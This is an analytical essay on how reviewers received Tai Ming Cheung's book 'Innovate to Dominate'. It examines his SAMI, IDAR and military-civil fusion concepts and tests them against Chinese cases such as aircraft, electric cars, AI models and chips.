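# How Tai Ming Cheung's "Innovate to Dominate" Was Received and Criticised

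## What does the book argue?

*Innovate to Dominate: The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State* examines how China under Xi Jinping, its leader since 2012, has combined technological innovation, economic development and national security in one state project. Cornell University Press published it in August 2022. Its author, Tai Ming Cheung, is a professor at the University of California San Diego and directs the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), a research network on international security. His earlier book, *Fortifying China* (2009), is about the Chinese defence industry.

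In an interview titled *Innovate to Dominate* on UC San Diego's news site, Cheung described the book as a second instalment of his earlier work, with the arms industry now only one part of a wider story. The book's chapters cover innovation policy, the internal security apparatus, the integration of civilian and military industry, the modernization of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and how China runs its largest technology projects, then compare China with the United States. Bitzinger's (2023) review, also titled *Innovate to Dominate*, traces the book to a decade-long research project with US Department of Defense funding.

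### The techno-security state

Cheung defines a techno-security state as an "innovation-centered, security-maximizing" regime. According to *China and the U.S. Compete for Global Techno-Security Dominance* (Cheung, 2022), a policy brief excerpted from the book, such a state gives priority to building technological, defence and national security capabilities because its leaders see serious threats and because domestic groups that favour security have a lot of influence. Cheung applies the term to both China and the United States.

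In *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State and its Strategic Implications*, a symposium paper drawn from the book, Cheung finds no single shock behind Xi's turn to security. In 2012 the outgoing leader, Hu Jintao, still thought the international balance was shifting in favour of peace. Xi, who had brooded on the collapse of the Soviet Union, ranked internal and political dangers above foreign military threats. By 2014 the official view was that China faced the most complicated circumstances in its history, although by Cheung's account its position had not worsened much. Rivalry with the United States then gave the pessimists better evidence for their view.

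Cheung (2022), in *Inside China's Techno-Security State*, counts five lines of effort that followed:

- a national security state that treats domestic and foreign dangers together
- an Innovation-Driven Development Strategy for the economy
- the strengthening of the military
- military-civil fusion (MCF), the policy of joining civilian and defence research and industry into one technology base
- "economic securitization", the attempt to protect key industries and supply chains from foreign pressure, which Xi added in the late 2010s

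In *Book Talk*, an interview for IGCC's podcast, Cheung (2022) said that the book concerns "strategic capabilities in the national security realm as opposed to the commercial marketplace". These capabilities include missiles, stealth aircraft and military satellites, so a Chinese company's success in selling phones is at best indirect evidence for or against the thesis. Cheung estimates that more than nine-tenths of the Chinese economy lies outside the techno-security state. The line between the security and commercial sectors is blurry, however, because military-civil fusion is intended to weaken it.

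### How the parts fit together

According to Bitzinger, the book argues that China builds these capabilities through three processes. Selective authoritarian mobilization and innovation (SAMI) organizes the effort. "Introduce, digest, assimilate, re-innovate" (IDAR) supplies technology that China lacks. Military-civil fusion widens the pool of people, firms and know-how that the other two can draw on.

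In the podcast interview, Cheung explained each letter of SAMI. The model is selective because leaders choose a small number of priority programmes. It is authoritarian because it is run from the top by the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's innermost leadership, and sometimes by Xi himself. Mobilization means that, once leaders have chosen, they can call on the best people and institutions from across the country. Innovation may be original (technology new to the world) or absorptive (copying, re-engineering and improving what others have invented).

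Three of the four letters in SAMI describe politics and administration, and Cheung means these to matter most. In *China's Effective Model of Technological Advancement*, the book's chapter on SAMI, Cheung (2022) grants that inventive thinking and research skill matter. But he attributes China's success in large, multi-year projects mainly to sustained attention from the leadership and to nationwide mobilization.

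Engineers also need technical knowledge to carry out orders from the top, and Chinese organizations obtain it through IDAR. They first acquire a foreign technology, legally or otherwise. Their engineers learn how it works, absorb it into domestic research and production, and then build an improved version. According to a report by the Indian think tank VIF on a talk Cheung gave there, his example is high-speed rail, for which Germany, Japan, France and Canada provided the technology. Bitzinger points out that Japan, South Korea and Brazil have followed similar strategies.

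Military-civil fusion is the most recent of the three to become a top-level policy. China had been trying to bring its civilian and defence economies together since the start of the century, with little success. In *China's Rise as a Global Military Technological Power*, a Paris lecture that presented an early version of the book's argument, Cheung (2018) blamed a lack of attention from senior leaders, an unclear strategy and poor coordination. Xi made fusion a national priority in 2015 and took charge of a new commission for it in 2017. The leadership approved a formal strategy in March 2018 but did not publish it.

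Suppose the leadership wants a new military communications system. Under SAMI, it names the project and assigns institutes and money. Under IDAR, the engineers master whatever useful foreign equipment they can get. Fusion lets them draw on civilian electronics firms, whose products may be more advanced than anything in the defence sector, and lets civilian industry use the results. The system may not work this way in practice, and Cheung has doubts about fusion in particular.

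The word "selective" also fits the model imperfectly. In the policy brief, Cheung says that top-down coordination can manage only a select number of high-priority projects, and that this limit is intentional. Yet Bitzinger understands him to argue that under Xi the model has grown until "everything is a priority". Cheung (2025) later changed the name in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, making the "S" stand for "Strong" and calling Xi's version SAMI 2.0, with selectivity no longer a core feature.

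### "Two Bombs, One Satellite"

The first example of SAMI was the crash programme that China began in the mid-1950s to build nuclear weapons, long-range ballistic missiles and satellites. The programme is known in China as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", which Cheung treats as the common Chinese name for SAMI itself.

In the 2025 report, Cheung writes that China's leaders had to be selective because the country was poor and ravaged by war, and its scientific base was rudimentary. They put their major funding into a handful of projects, mostly for strategic deterrence. The Party's top ranks ran these projects directly, and from 1962 they did so through the Central Special Commission, which oversaw all of them.

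The state then mobilized materials, people and institutions from across the national system, which partly made up for weak science. This was difficult despite the Maoist state's all-powerful image, because the bureaucracy and the economy were deeply fragmented. Acute threats from abroad made mobilization drives easy to justify.

China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970. Cheung writes in the symposium paper that the development of strategic weapons in the 1960s and 1970s was one of the few times the PLA achieved self-sufficiency in advanced arms. The development of conventional weapons went much worse, held back by early dependence on Soviet technology and by poor coordination.

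Despite this success, output was low. By Cheung's account, the innovation took place in research and development and does not seem to have reached the production line. Cheung also says that the strategic sector mainly pursued original innovation, because it could not get foreign technology, while the rest of Chinese science and industry mostly imitated. But the United States and the Soviet Union had already built bombs, missiles and satellites. Chinese engineers had to work out for themselves how to build what others had shown to be possible, which is a considerable feat but a different one from creating a technology new to the world.

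China's later use of the model varied with how threatened its leaders felt. Deng Xiaoping prioritised economic growth and drastically cut funding for strategic programmes. China's leaders revived the model after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. They saw the attack as a grave threat and started the 995 programme, under which the PLA and the weapons industry began work on anti-ship ballistic missiles, hypersonic systems, anti-satellite weapons and stealth fighters.

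### Statist and anti-statist models

The United States has also run crash programmes. Bitzinger calls the Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bomb, a classic example of SAMI. Cheung distinguishes the two countries by how they normally operate. In China's statist model, the party-state handles ownership, control and management. Under the American anti-statist model, the government provides much of the money and says what the military wants, and private firms largely decide how to deliver it. In the brief, Cheung compares the two on five factors.

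| Factor | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Centralized, from the top down | Shared among several agencies, from the bottom up |
| Means of getting firms to take part | Administrative controls and penalties ("controlled interdependence") | Incentives such as cost sharing ("governed interdependence") |
| Mixing of public and private, civilian and military | Early stage, with the public sector dominant | Mature, with hybrids such as federally funded research centres |
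| View of the other as a threat | High priority since the end of the 1990s | Serious concern only from the late 2010s |
| Foreign technology | Heavy dependence, with self-reliance as the goal | Largely self-sufficient, and an exporter |

Cheung sees some overlap between the American and Chinese systems. Strong forces in the United States have favoured a large role for government, and markets have become more important in China, though less in the security sector than elsewhere. He also complains that American defence procurement has become rigid and averse to risk, so the Pentagon deals mostly with contractors it already knows and misses much of the most inventive commercial industry.

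The obvious precedent is the Cold War, which the statist side lost. Cheung accepts that the Soviet model had fundamental weaknesses but argues that China has mitigated some of them and has more strengths. The economic and technological gap between the rivals is also much narrower than it was in the Cold War.

### From absorption to original innovation

Absorbing foreign technology served China well. Cheung said in the interview that China was a second- or third-rank technological power at the start of the century. By 2022 he saw pockets of excellence in supercomputing, quantum technology and space, with most other fields half a generation to a generation behind the leaders. The Chinese authorities concluded that copying would never put China in the lead, and they are now trying to become original innovators.

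Cheung writes in his symposium paper that the Xi administration wants China to stop being a "catch-up imitator" and to rank among the world's best original innovators before the mid-2030s. China also aims to have largely completed its military modernization by 2035 and to have a world-leading force by 2050.

Cheung expects China to keep absorbing foreign technology in the meantime. In the brief he calls this a proven strategy with low risk and high reward, whereas original innovation is slow and risky, so access to foreign know-how remains essential for the parts of the system that are still catching up. The shift also requires the state to govern differently. Cheung describes a tentative move towards "steered interdependence", in which officials set broad directions instead of managing every detail, and raise some of the money on financial markets. After the government cracked down on Alibaba,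 Tencent and ByteDance in 2021, he wondered whether the experiment was over.

By 2025 Cheung was saying that China was developing original innovation alongside its older system for absorbing foreign technology. He thought it would need at least another one to two decades to become world-class at original innovation, which is later than the official target.

### Weaknesses and forecast

In the interview, Cheung was fairly blunt about the model's faults. He said that the state picks winners and losers, often badly. Control from the top leaves little of the competition that innovation needs, and there is little transparency. Generous funding and momentum have helped China offset these faults, but this depends on continued funding, and the economy was already slowing when he spoke.

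The China Project's review of the book, *China is the U.S.'s techno-security bogeyman*, quotes Cheung on the "lack of a robust institutional system" for military-civil fusion. Chinese professionals typically spend their whole careers inside one closed bureaucratic system, and the state has done little to train people to work across the civilian and military sides.

Cheung sees Xi as the gravest risk to SAMI, even though Xi's attention is what makes it work. The book argues that the open-ended concentration of power in one man endangers the techno-security state and China more generally. When Lindsay Morgan, the podcast's host, raised this with Cheung, he said it involved a paradox. Xi's long tenure gives him time to impose a strategic vision and brings some stability for now, but it also turns his leadership into an echo chamber, where careful subordinates tell him what he wants to hear and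 few institutions can check a mistake. Mao, who stayed in power until he died, left stagnation and a loss of direction.

Cheung judged in 2022 that the United States was still much stronger and more innovative than China, but that its lead was steadily eroding. If Washington repairs its procurement system and works more closely with allies on technology, he expects it to keep global leadership over the long term, though by a shrinking margin. Staying well ahead would take deeper reform. To catch up or lead, China would have to loosen direct state control, fully implement military-civil fusion and improve its central coordination of emerging technologies, where he thinks early state intervention can do more than the market. If the United States and its partners thoroughly cut technological ties with China, its ambitions would be in grave doubt.

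Cheung reported that the Chinese authorities expected to overtake the United States by mid-century, but he himself called the outcome "up for grabs". Three years later he still thought China had a long way to go overall, but saw it beginning to catch up in nuclear fusion, quantum computing and communications, hypersonics and high-performance computing. By then the second Trump administration had begun cutting federal research funding, and Cheung warned that if the cuts persisted, China might reach American levels and move ahead "sooner rather than later".

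## How did reviewers judge the book?

The reviewers liked the book, but there were few of them, and only one of the full reviews came from an established specialist writing in a scholarly journal.

That specialist is Richard Bitzinger of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, who reviewed the book in the academic journal *The China Quarterly* in February 2023. Bitzinger calls it "an important contribution" to understanding a "potentially sinister national security state". The China Project, a US-based news site about China, recommends the book as a detailed reference guide and praises Cheung for contradicting familiar rhetoric about Chinese technology. In the third full review, for the Nepali think tank NIICE, Manoj Karki finds the book well researched and essential reading for policymakers and academics. Karki was a master's student in international relations at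 Jawaharlal Nehru University in India when he wrote the review, so Bitzinger is better placed to say whether Cheung has added anything to the scholarship.

Two other reviews add less. *Strategic Analysis*, an Indian journal of defence and security, published an essay on the book in January 2023. It opens with the October 2022 Party congress, which gave Xi a third term, and raises the questions of whether he will turn China into a superpower and what stands in his way. Cheung asks the same questions, but raising them does not amount to a judgement of his answers.

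The warmest praise comes from *China Essentials*, the newsletter of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin. The Portobello Bookshop, an online bookseller, quotes two sentences from it, which call this an "excellent book" and say that Cheung argues "compellingly". The bookseller may have left out criticism, since it also quotes The China Project on the "truths" in the book but omits its warning that the book is "not light reading". MERICS's reviewers do criticise books they like. In *China Essentials* (2022) for 22 September, Gregor Sebastian praised Henry Sanderson's *Volt Rush*, a book on battery supply chains, but wanted more on China's attempts to reduce its dependence on imported raw materials.

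### Research and readability

All three full reviews praise the research. The China Project credits Cheung with a "rigorous examination of hundreds of documents", which is consistent with the book's bibliography of more than forty pages. Bitzinger says the book breaks a lot of new ground, especially in assessing how China has tried to exploit military-civil fusion. He considers the chapter on fusion, the longest at about sixty pages, "easily the best". Karki admires how Cheung combines history, policy analysis and theory.

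The book's thoroughness makes it hard to read. Bitzinger warns that it is dense, and describes even his favourite chapter, the one on fusion, as full of acronyms, policy pronouncements, government initiatives, graphs and matrixes. The China Project compares the book to a textbook. The reviews alone require readers to learn SAMI, IDAR, MCF, TSS (the techno-security state) and IDDS (the Innovation-Driven Development Strategy). A chapter that goes through one government initiative after another is tiring to read from start to finish, but very useful for reference. Neither reviewer holds the density against Cheung's argument.

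### Old strategies under new names

Bitzinger is less impressed by the novelty of Cheung's concepts. He regards IDAR as essentially another case of "technonationalism", a common strategy in which a state builds up its own industry, often with foreign technology. Richard Samuels had described something very similar in *Rich Nation, Strong Army* (1994), a study of Japan's postwar arms industry. Samuels divided the Japanese approach into indigenization, diffusion and nurturing. As Bitzinger explains it, Japan acquired technology, assimilated it and spread it through its industrial base, then developed it further in its own research, which is close to IDAR's "introduce, digest, assimilate, re-innovate".

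The point affects how much the book explains, though Bitzinger does not press it. If Japan, South Korea and Brazil also absorbed foreign technology as China did, that alone cannot explain anything peculiar to China. The explanation would have to be the scale of the Chinese effort, the way its parts combine, or the motive behind it.

Karki emphasises China's motives. He connects the book to developmental state theory, which studies governments that direct economic growth, often through central planning, and says Cheung adds security to it. Programmes such as Made in China 2025, an industrial plan to upgrade Chinese manufacturing, are meant to make the country safer and less dependent on others as well as richer. Karki describes Cheung's argument fairly, but the evidence for that argument is mostly what Chinese leaders have said.

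### What official documents can show

Cheung's chapter *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State* illustrates the method well. He argues that development was by far the most important national priority from Deng Xiaoping to Hu Jintao, and that Xi has raised security to the same level or higher. As evidence, he quotes Xi insisting on security issues as well as development at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission in April 2014, and calling them "two wheels in the same driving mechanism" the following year.

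Xi's words to his own officials are strong evidence of his priorities. He is telling the bureaucracy what to work on, so his words have consequences even if he exaggerates. Official papers are also a sound basis for describing institutions, including which commissions exist, who chairs them and what they are supposed to oversee.

Complaints by leaders are even more revealing, because leaders seldom invent failings in a system they run. Bitzinger cites a 2015 speech, quoted in the book, in which Xi laments that fusion lacks policies, ideas, top-level coordination and management systems. But a gloomy account was also useful to Xi, since a record of poor coordination helped to justify his later decision to take personal charge of fusion.

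None of the reviewers discusses the main limit of such sources, which is that they cannot establish whether a programme worked. A plan for self-sufficiency in computer chips is evidence that the leadership wants the chips, but it does not show whether a factory can make them, at what cost, or with whose machines.

The same September 2022 issue of the MERICS newsletter contains an example unrelated to Cheung's book. The Shanghai chipmaker SMIC appeared to have taken a big step towards producing advanced 7-nanometre-class chips, which looked like a triumph when judged against Beijing's stated goals. Antonia Hmaidi, a MERICS analyst, called it "more of a political statement than a true achievement" because the process was inefficient, hard to adapt to smaller chips, and reliant on equipment from the United States, Europe or Japan. She added that SMIC's processes were good enough for most applications.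 Both judgements required knowing how the company made its chips, which she could not have learned from policy documents.

Cheung draws on case studies as well as plans, and he judges results when he finds that early strategic weapons hardly reached the production line. But much of his subject is secret, and increasingly so. The China Project reports that American pressure has led China to conceal its work on fusion since 2019. Outsiders therefore have the least evidence about the period that interests them most, and official silence is consistent with either rapid progress or failure.

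### The Pentagon's money

Bitzinger and The China Project both mention the US Defense Department funding behind the book. The China Project adds that the wider project has traced threats to the United States in national security, economics and technology since 2009. Neither treats the money as a source of bias. Bitzinger mentions it in his opening paragraph without further comment, and The China Project presents it as part of Washington's effort to understand a rival. Karki does not mention it.

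Reviewers could reasonably have asked more about the funding. Its most likely effect is on the choice of question. A project set up to study security challenges to the United States will tend to treat Chinese science policy as one, and to give less attention to the large part of it that concerns health, farming or consumer goods. Cheung partly guards against this by limiting his thesis to strategic capabilities and leaving out most of the economy.

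There is less sign that the funding determined his answers. Cheung ridicules the American picture of military-civil fusion as a "dark-of-the-night boogeyman", in a passage that The China Project quotes, and he sharply criticises the Pentagon's own procurement system. The fusion chapter would not help a department that wanted China to look more frightening. But his broader message that the American lead is shrinking suits people who ask Congress for defence budgets. The funding is a reason to check Cheung's framing carefully, but it does not refute any particular finding.

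### Conflicting accounts of military-civil fusion

The reviewers disagree about what the book's most admired chapter says. Karki takes it to show that fusion already works. He says China has integrated civilian industries with its military capabilities and can channel resources more effectively without a traditional arms race. He describes the result as a "symbiotic relationship" in which defence and the civilian economy strengthen each other.

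The China Project's reviewer reached almost the opposite conclusion, writing that much of the book is about fusion "or a lack thereof" and that Cheung considers it a misconception that fusion pervades Chinese society and the economy. Bitzinger is closer to this view than to Karki's. He takes Cheung to imply that SAMI and IDAR need fusion to succeed, but he also reports "significant structural, normative, institutional and operational obstacles" to it.

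Cheung's own words mostly support Bitzinger and The China Project. He called the chapter "The Promise and Peril of Military-Civil Fusion". The "golden key to unlocking China's vast techno-security potential" is his description of what Chinese policymakers believe full integration would be. He reports a "critical weakness" in the institutions behind fusion and places China well behind the United States in combining civilian and military work. Karki seems to have mistaken the policymakers' hopes for results, which is easy to do because the book describes so many official plans in such detail.

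The misreading also weakens one of Karki's three criticisms. He says the book touches only briefly on internal problems such as corruption and bureaucratic inefficiency, but bureaucratic obstacles are a major theme of its longest chapter. He may have a better case on corruption, which neither of the other full reviews mentions. Karki also suspects Cheung of assuming that top-down control will keep succeeding, and there is some evidence for this. The chapter on SAMI is titled "China's Effective Model of Technological Advancement", and the publisher's description, which the Portobello Bookshop reproduces, calls state-led mobilization "a winning formula so far", though it also warns that the "sternest test" is still to come. Finally, Karki says the book leaves questions open about how the United States and other countries will respond to China. This matters because Cheung's forecast depends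 heavily on what Washington and its partners do.

The China Project goes too far the other way when it concludes that Cheung thinks China's techno-security state "modest". According to its review, the techno-security state takes up about 3.5 per cent of GDP in China and about 6 per cent in the United States. The difference is real, but 3.5 per cent of the world's second-largest economy is still an enormous sum. Weak military-civil fusion does not imply a weak techno-security state, either. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964, half a century before Xi made fusion a national priority. Cheung presents the Chinese system as a serious competitor with a serious defect when he claims, in a sentence that The China Project itself quotes, that without "meaningful integration" it will be "severely handicapped" in competing with its rivals.

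A smaller disagreement concerns China's intentions. Karki writes that under Xi the country has been moving from a defensive to an offensive posture. The China Project limits that shift to the Asia-Pacific, where it says China is seeking alliances and trying to change the existing order, and says China remains on the defensive elsewhere. Karki omits this regional limit, which makes Cheung sound more alarmed than he does in The China Project's account.

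Reviewers agreed that military-civil fusion faces obstacles but disagreed about how much danger China poses. The China Project's reviewer sees the obstacles as a reason for Washington to calm down and choose its measures more carefully. Bitzinger also doubts that such a controlled system can innovate freely, but thinks that even a partly successful techno-security state could seriously challenge the United States for military and economic primacy. Cheung's views offer support to both reviewers, since he believes that Washington has exaggerated fusion and that the American lead over China is eroding.

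## Can state mobilization produce original innovation?

When a government copies a jet engine, its officials can assign each part of the job to an institute and measure progress against the original. If a component fails, the engineers know that a solution exists because someone else has found it. Under these conditions, putting money and talent into one big programme saves time.

Most of these advantages disappear in original innovation, because nobody knows which approach will work, or whether any will. If planners put all the best people on one approach and it fails, those people's work is wasted. It is safer to let many teams try different approaches and to drop the failures quickly. But this takes engineers who will risk failing and officials who will report bad news, and both are harder to find when the country's leader has personally endorsed a project. SAMI, Cheung's model of top-down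 mobilization, might therefore suit a country that is catching up but hold back one that wants to lead.

The historical record is mixed. The Manhattan Project created a new kind of weapon, so state mobilization can do more than copy. But the project started after physicists had discovered nuclear fission. Its managers also concentrated money on the project while pursuing several ways of making the bomb's fuel at once.

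Mobilization can also fail at copying. Kennedy (2026), in *The Power of Innovation*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the example of ballpoint pen tips. In 2015 Premier Li Keqiang complained that China depended on Switzerland and Japan for them. The government gave Chinese producers more than $20 million, and two years later a state-owned steelmaker announced that it had mastered the machining, but imports were still growing in 2023.

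### When everything is a priority

Bitzinger first objects that SAMI no longer serves its purpose when it is applied to everything. Leaders who assign the best engineers to one project must take them from others, so they cannot do this for every project at once. Bitzinger takes this premise from Cheung, but it still weakens the model.

Cheung offers a partial reply in his 2025 report, where he attributes China's old selectivity to poverty, which no longer applies. China's share of the world's research and development spending rose from 4 per cent in 2000 to 26 per cent in 2023, according to *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) for the American research organization RAND. With that much money, China can afford many more programmes.

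But SAMI also depends on the attention of top leaders, and Xi's time doesn't grow with the economy. In his 2022 interview Cheung already called Xi "overextended". The Party has since tried to share the work by creating a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023. It is led by Ding Xuexiang, Xi's former chief of staff and a materials scientist by training, and at first met about every three months. It is too early to know whether a commission can replace the leader's personal interest.

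China's list of priorities is long. DiPippo and colleagues report that the five-year plan for 2026–2030 promises "extraordinary measures" in fields including chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. It also names ten new industries for special support.

### Catch-up in other countries

Bitzinger's second objection is that other countries have also built up industries by absorbing foreign technology. South Korea did this with cars and shipbuilding, and Brazil became a leading aircraft manufacturer the same way.

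Cheung has little reason to dispute this. In 2025 he even recommended that the US government appoint a cabinet-rank science chief modelled on Vannevar Bush, who helped build the American system during the Second World War.

DiPippo and colleagues write that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan reduced state intervention as they approached the technological frontier, while China is increasing it. These precedents are therefore good evidence that a state can organize efforts to absorb existing technology, but they don't support Xi's attempt to reach original innovation through tighter control.

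Brazil is also an awkward precedent because China has itself depended on Brazilian aircraft. It founded the state-owned aircraft maker COMAC in 2008 partly to stop relying on regional jets from Brazil's Embraer and Canada's Bombardier. By the end of 2024, Kennedy reports, COMAC had delivered only 16 of its larger C919 airliners, fewer than Boeing or Airbus builds in a month. Western companies supply the engines and most of the other critical systems.

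Kennedy gives several reasons for this. Engine makers rely on know-how that their engineers have built up over decades, much of it unwritten. Manufacturers sell only a few thousand aircraft a year worldwide, so a newcomer gets little practice. COMAC is also bureaucratic. It has hired several hundred foreign experts, but it gives them little authority and keeps them apart from their Chinese colleagues.

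This is a serious failure for SAMI. Chinese leaders have made a domestic airliner a high priority since the 1970s, the goal was clear, and Cheung counts aviation as part of the techno-security state. DiPippo and colleagues list the C919's entry into commercial service among China's achievements. It is one, but the C919 is still far from being a plane that airlines would choose over a Boeing.

### Control and risk

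Bitzinger's third objection is his fear that Xi's personal power and tight control "could severely retard innovation and suppress technological risk-taking". He thinks artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, cloud computing and advanced microelectronics are especially at risk.

Cheung shares the worry about Xi, but he argues that China has changed how it mobilizes. Under what officials call the "new whole-of-nation system", teams from different industries compete to join projects, and private money supplements state funding. Cheung's example is Chang'e 4, which made the first landing on the far side of the Moon. Its managers accepted research bids from institutions outside the aerospace industry, whereas planners would once have given the whole job to a single institute.

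That is a sensible answer to the problem of betting on one approach. But large state-owned enterprises lead the two dozen national research consortia that the government has formed under the new system, and Kennedy blames this kind of organization for some of COMAC's troubles. DiPippo and colleagues also cite research finding that centralization under Xi has made local officials follow central orders more closely and experiment less, at a measurable economic cost. That research concerns policy experiments, so it only indirectly supports Bitzinger's fear about engineers.

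Karki's broader suspicion that Cheung takes the success of top-down control for granted is a little unfair. In 2022 Cheung still placed most Chinese technology at least half a generation behind the leaders, and he said the model needed strong funding to succeed.

China is now testing that condition. DiPippo and colleagues find that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government purchasing have levelled off or fallen since about 2022, because local governments are short of money. Beijing increasingly orders companies and institutions to support its priorities at their own expense. Research spending is still rising, so the shortage has mainly affected industry. But Karki's doubt is better supported now than it would have been when the book came out.

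### Other explanations for Chinese innovation

All of this assumes that the state's power to mobilize is what matters most. Several scholars explain China's progress differently.

Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told The Wire China that many scholars believed a dictatorship could industrialize by copying but would then stall. To go further, it would need to innovate, which requires letting information flow freely and letting people move around and start companies, but those freedoms can bring a dictator down.

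Lind (2025), in *Autocracy 2.0*, argues that China's leaders escaped this dilemma through "smart authoritarianism". They opened up parts of the economy and the universities, while keeping political control through quieter methods such as digital surveillance. They also adjust as they go, and in an essay for the Taipei Times, Lind points to the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020 and the easing from 2023. She accepts that such a regime gives up some growth to stay in power.

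On what the state does right, Cheung emphasises its power to command people and money, while Lind emphasises its willingness to leave them alone. Both could be correct about different parts of the economy, because Cheung's thesis covers less than a tenth of it.

Lind also uses a wider definition of innovation. In *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, a review of her book, Bequelin (2026) quotes her as saying that China has excelled at "process innovation", such as cutting a few seconds or dollars from production, and has been weaker at science-based invention. Her best examples, solar panels, electric cars and drones, are strong evidence against the old idea that autocracies can only copy, but weaker evidence that China creates technology new to the world.

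Bequelin, a China analyst at Yale Law School, doubts that any single formula explains China's success. He notes that China industrialized when conditions favored low-cost exporters, and that it had a huge home market and a large entrepreneurial diaspora. He finds it unclear whether authoritarianism caused China's success or only looks effective because China succeeded. He does not mention Cheung, but the same doubt applies to Cheung's SAMI model.

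In *Demystifying China's Innovation Machine* (2021), Zhang, Dodgson and Gann put more weight on entrepreneurs. They compare Chinese innovation to a natural ecosystem, in which entrepreneurs innovate from below and officials adapt their policies to what works. They deny that an all-powerful government created or controls it. If they are right, anyone who studies mainly official plans will give the state too much credit.

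Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks the debate pays too much attention to invention. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), he argues that scholars should give more weight to a country's ability to spread new technology through its economy. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, distinguishes "innovation capacity", the ability to produce breakthroughs first, from "diffusion capacity", the ability to adopt them widely. A country can be good at one and poor at the other, and Ding finds China weaker at diffusion.

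This challenges Cheung less than it seems to. Ding (2023) testified to the US Senate that his argument was mainly about economic growth and had less bearing on other ways technology affects national security. A country needs only a modest number of hypersonic missiles to worry its rivals, and the missiles don't have to spread through the economy. Diffusion matters much more for military-civil fusion, and Cheung acknowledged in 2025 that China was still trying to fix "poor levels of commercialization and technology adoption".

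These writers have mostly worked independently of Cheung. *Demystifying China's Innovation Machine* came out eight months before his book. Lind does not mention him in her interview or her essay, and Ding criticises a general habit among scholars of national power. Kennedy thanks Cheung for his expertise and cites him on military-civil integration, and DiPippo and colleagues refer readers to his 2025 report for more on science policy. But both studies were written for other purposes, so readers have to piece together any test of SAMI from their findings.

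### What state support has achieved

DiPippo and colleagues conclude that state policy has made a "meaningful" but uneven contribution to China's technological rise. As evidence of the rise, they cite the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's finding that China leads in research output in 66 of the 74 technologies the institute tracks. China also makes well over half of the world's electric vehicles and dominates battery and solar panel production.

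It is much harder to say how much of this the state caused. Officials often increase support for an industry that is already doing well, so they may be reinforcing success more than creating it. DiPippo and colleagues find that policy has been better at expanding inputs, such as research budgets and the supply of engineers, than at directing them to the people who would use them best. They cite an International Monetary Fund study estimating that badly directed industrial policy has lowered China's productivity by about 1.2 per cent and its GDP by up to 2 per cent. In another study they cite, more productive companies were less likely to receive subsidies.

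Electric cars illustrate both sides of the argument. In the mid-2000s the state made the bold choice to shift its support from the car industry as a whole to electric and hybrid vehicles. Wan Gang, a science minister and former Audi engineer, saw a chance to leap past foreign companies that were committed to petrol engines. Kennedy estimates that the industry received at least $231 billion in state support up to 2023, equal to 19 per cent of its sales.

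But the companies that made the most of it were not the ones planners had in mind. Beijing had originally relied on joint ventures between state-owned and foreign carmakers, which left the Chinese partners dependent on foreign technology. Private companies such as BYD and Geely entered the industry despite rules meant to keep them out, and officials accepted them only after they had done well. So although the state chose the technology, competition largely determined which companies succeeded. Engineers in the United States, Europe and Japan, not China, had first developed the electric car, but their employers had treated it as a niche product.

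That competition was wasteful, with local governments subsidizing rival factories and companies fighting price wars. Beijing now wants to stop the waste, but DiPippo and colleagues warn that the same rivalry produced the speed and low costs that made Chinese companies competitive, so officials may find it hard to cut the waste without losing those advantages. This is also a problem for SAMI, which has little room for duplicated effort.

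### AI models and chips

Bitzinger's fear about risk-taking looks least justified today in AI. Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, although these are some months behind the strongest American systems. In 2022 Cheung thought China's strength in AI lay more in its use of information than in the technology itself, but that judgement is now out of date.

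However, this success offers little support for SAMI. DeepSeek, whose open models drew worldwide attention to Chinese AI, is a private company that grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba, another leading developer, was a target of the crackdown on technology companies. According to DiPippo and colleagues, Beijing deliberately leaves fast-moving fields such as AI, biotechnology and drones to private companies and steers them through incentives and political oversight. It gives capital-intensive and security-sensitive industries to state-owned enterprises.

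The state still deserves some of the credit. It made AI a priority and paid for much of the education behind it. Most of DeepSeek's engineers trained in China, as Lind points out. But many governments fund universities and name favoured industries. SAMI would require leaders to have chosen and staffed DeepSeek, which they did not do, so Lind's explanation fits this case better than Cheung's.

The chip industry fits SAMI more closely. China launched a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, and Kennedy puts the spending over the following decade at more than $140 billion. SMIC, which the state created as a national champion, had become the world's third-largest contract chipmaker by mid-2025, but Kennedy reports that it was two to three generations behind the Taiwanese leader, TSMC. An estimated 20 to 40 per cent of the chips on an SMIC wafer worked, compared with about 90 per cent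 at TSMC.

The weakness in manufacturing also holds back Chinese AI. Huawei and Alibaba design AI chips, but these have less computing power than chips from the American company Nvidia, which has more than 90 per cent of the world market. TSMC will not make Chinese designers' most advanced chips, so the designers must compete for SMIC's limited capacity. Kennedy calls China's record in advanced chips a "disruptive failure" and expects Nvidia to keep improving, probably faster than its Chinese rivals.

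Whether a project is private or state-backed does not by itself explain its success or failure. Chip factories are much harder to build than AI models are to train, and export controls prevent SMIC from buying the best manufacturing equipment. SMIC might have done far better without those controls, or far worse without the state's money. The state-backed chip industry has also had successes. YMTC, a memory-chip maker that China launched in 2016 as part of its national drive, has narrowed the gap with the leading South Korean producers and developed a new way of bonding memory to the circuits that control it.

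The comparison between AI and advanced chips counts against one version of Cheung's argument, in which state mobilization is the main reason for China's progress. Chinese AI moved close to the frontier with little state mobilization, while China's advanced chips remain well behind despite a great deal of it.

### Space, quantum technology and weapons

The best evidence for SAMI comes from fields where the state is the main customer. DiPippo and colleagues credit China with the first quantum communications satellite, Micius, and the first samples brought back from the far side of the Moon. Both were state programmes, and there was no finished foreign model to copy for either.

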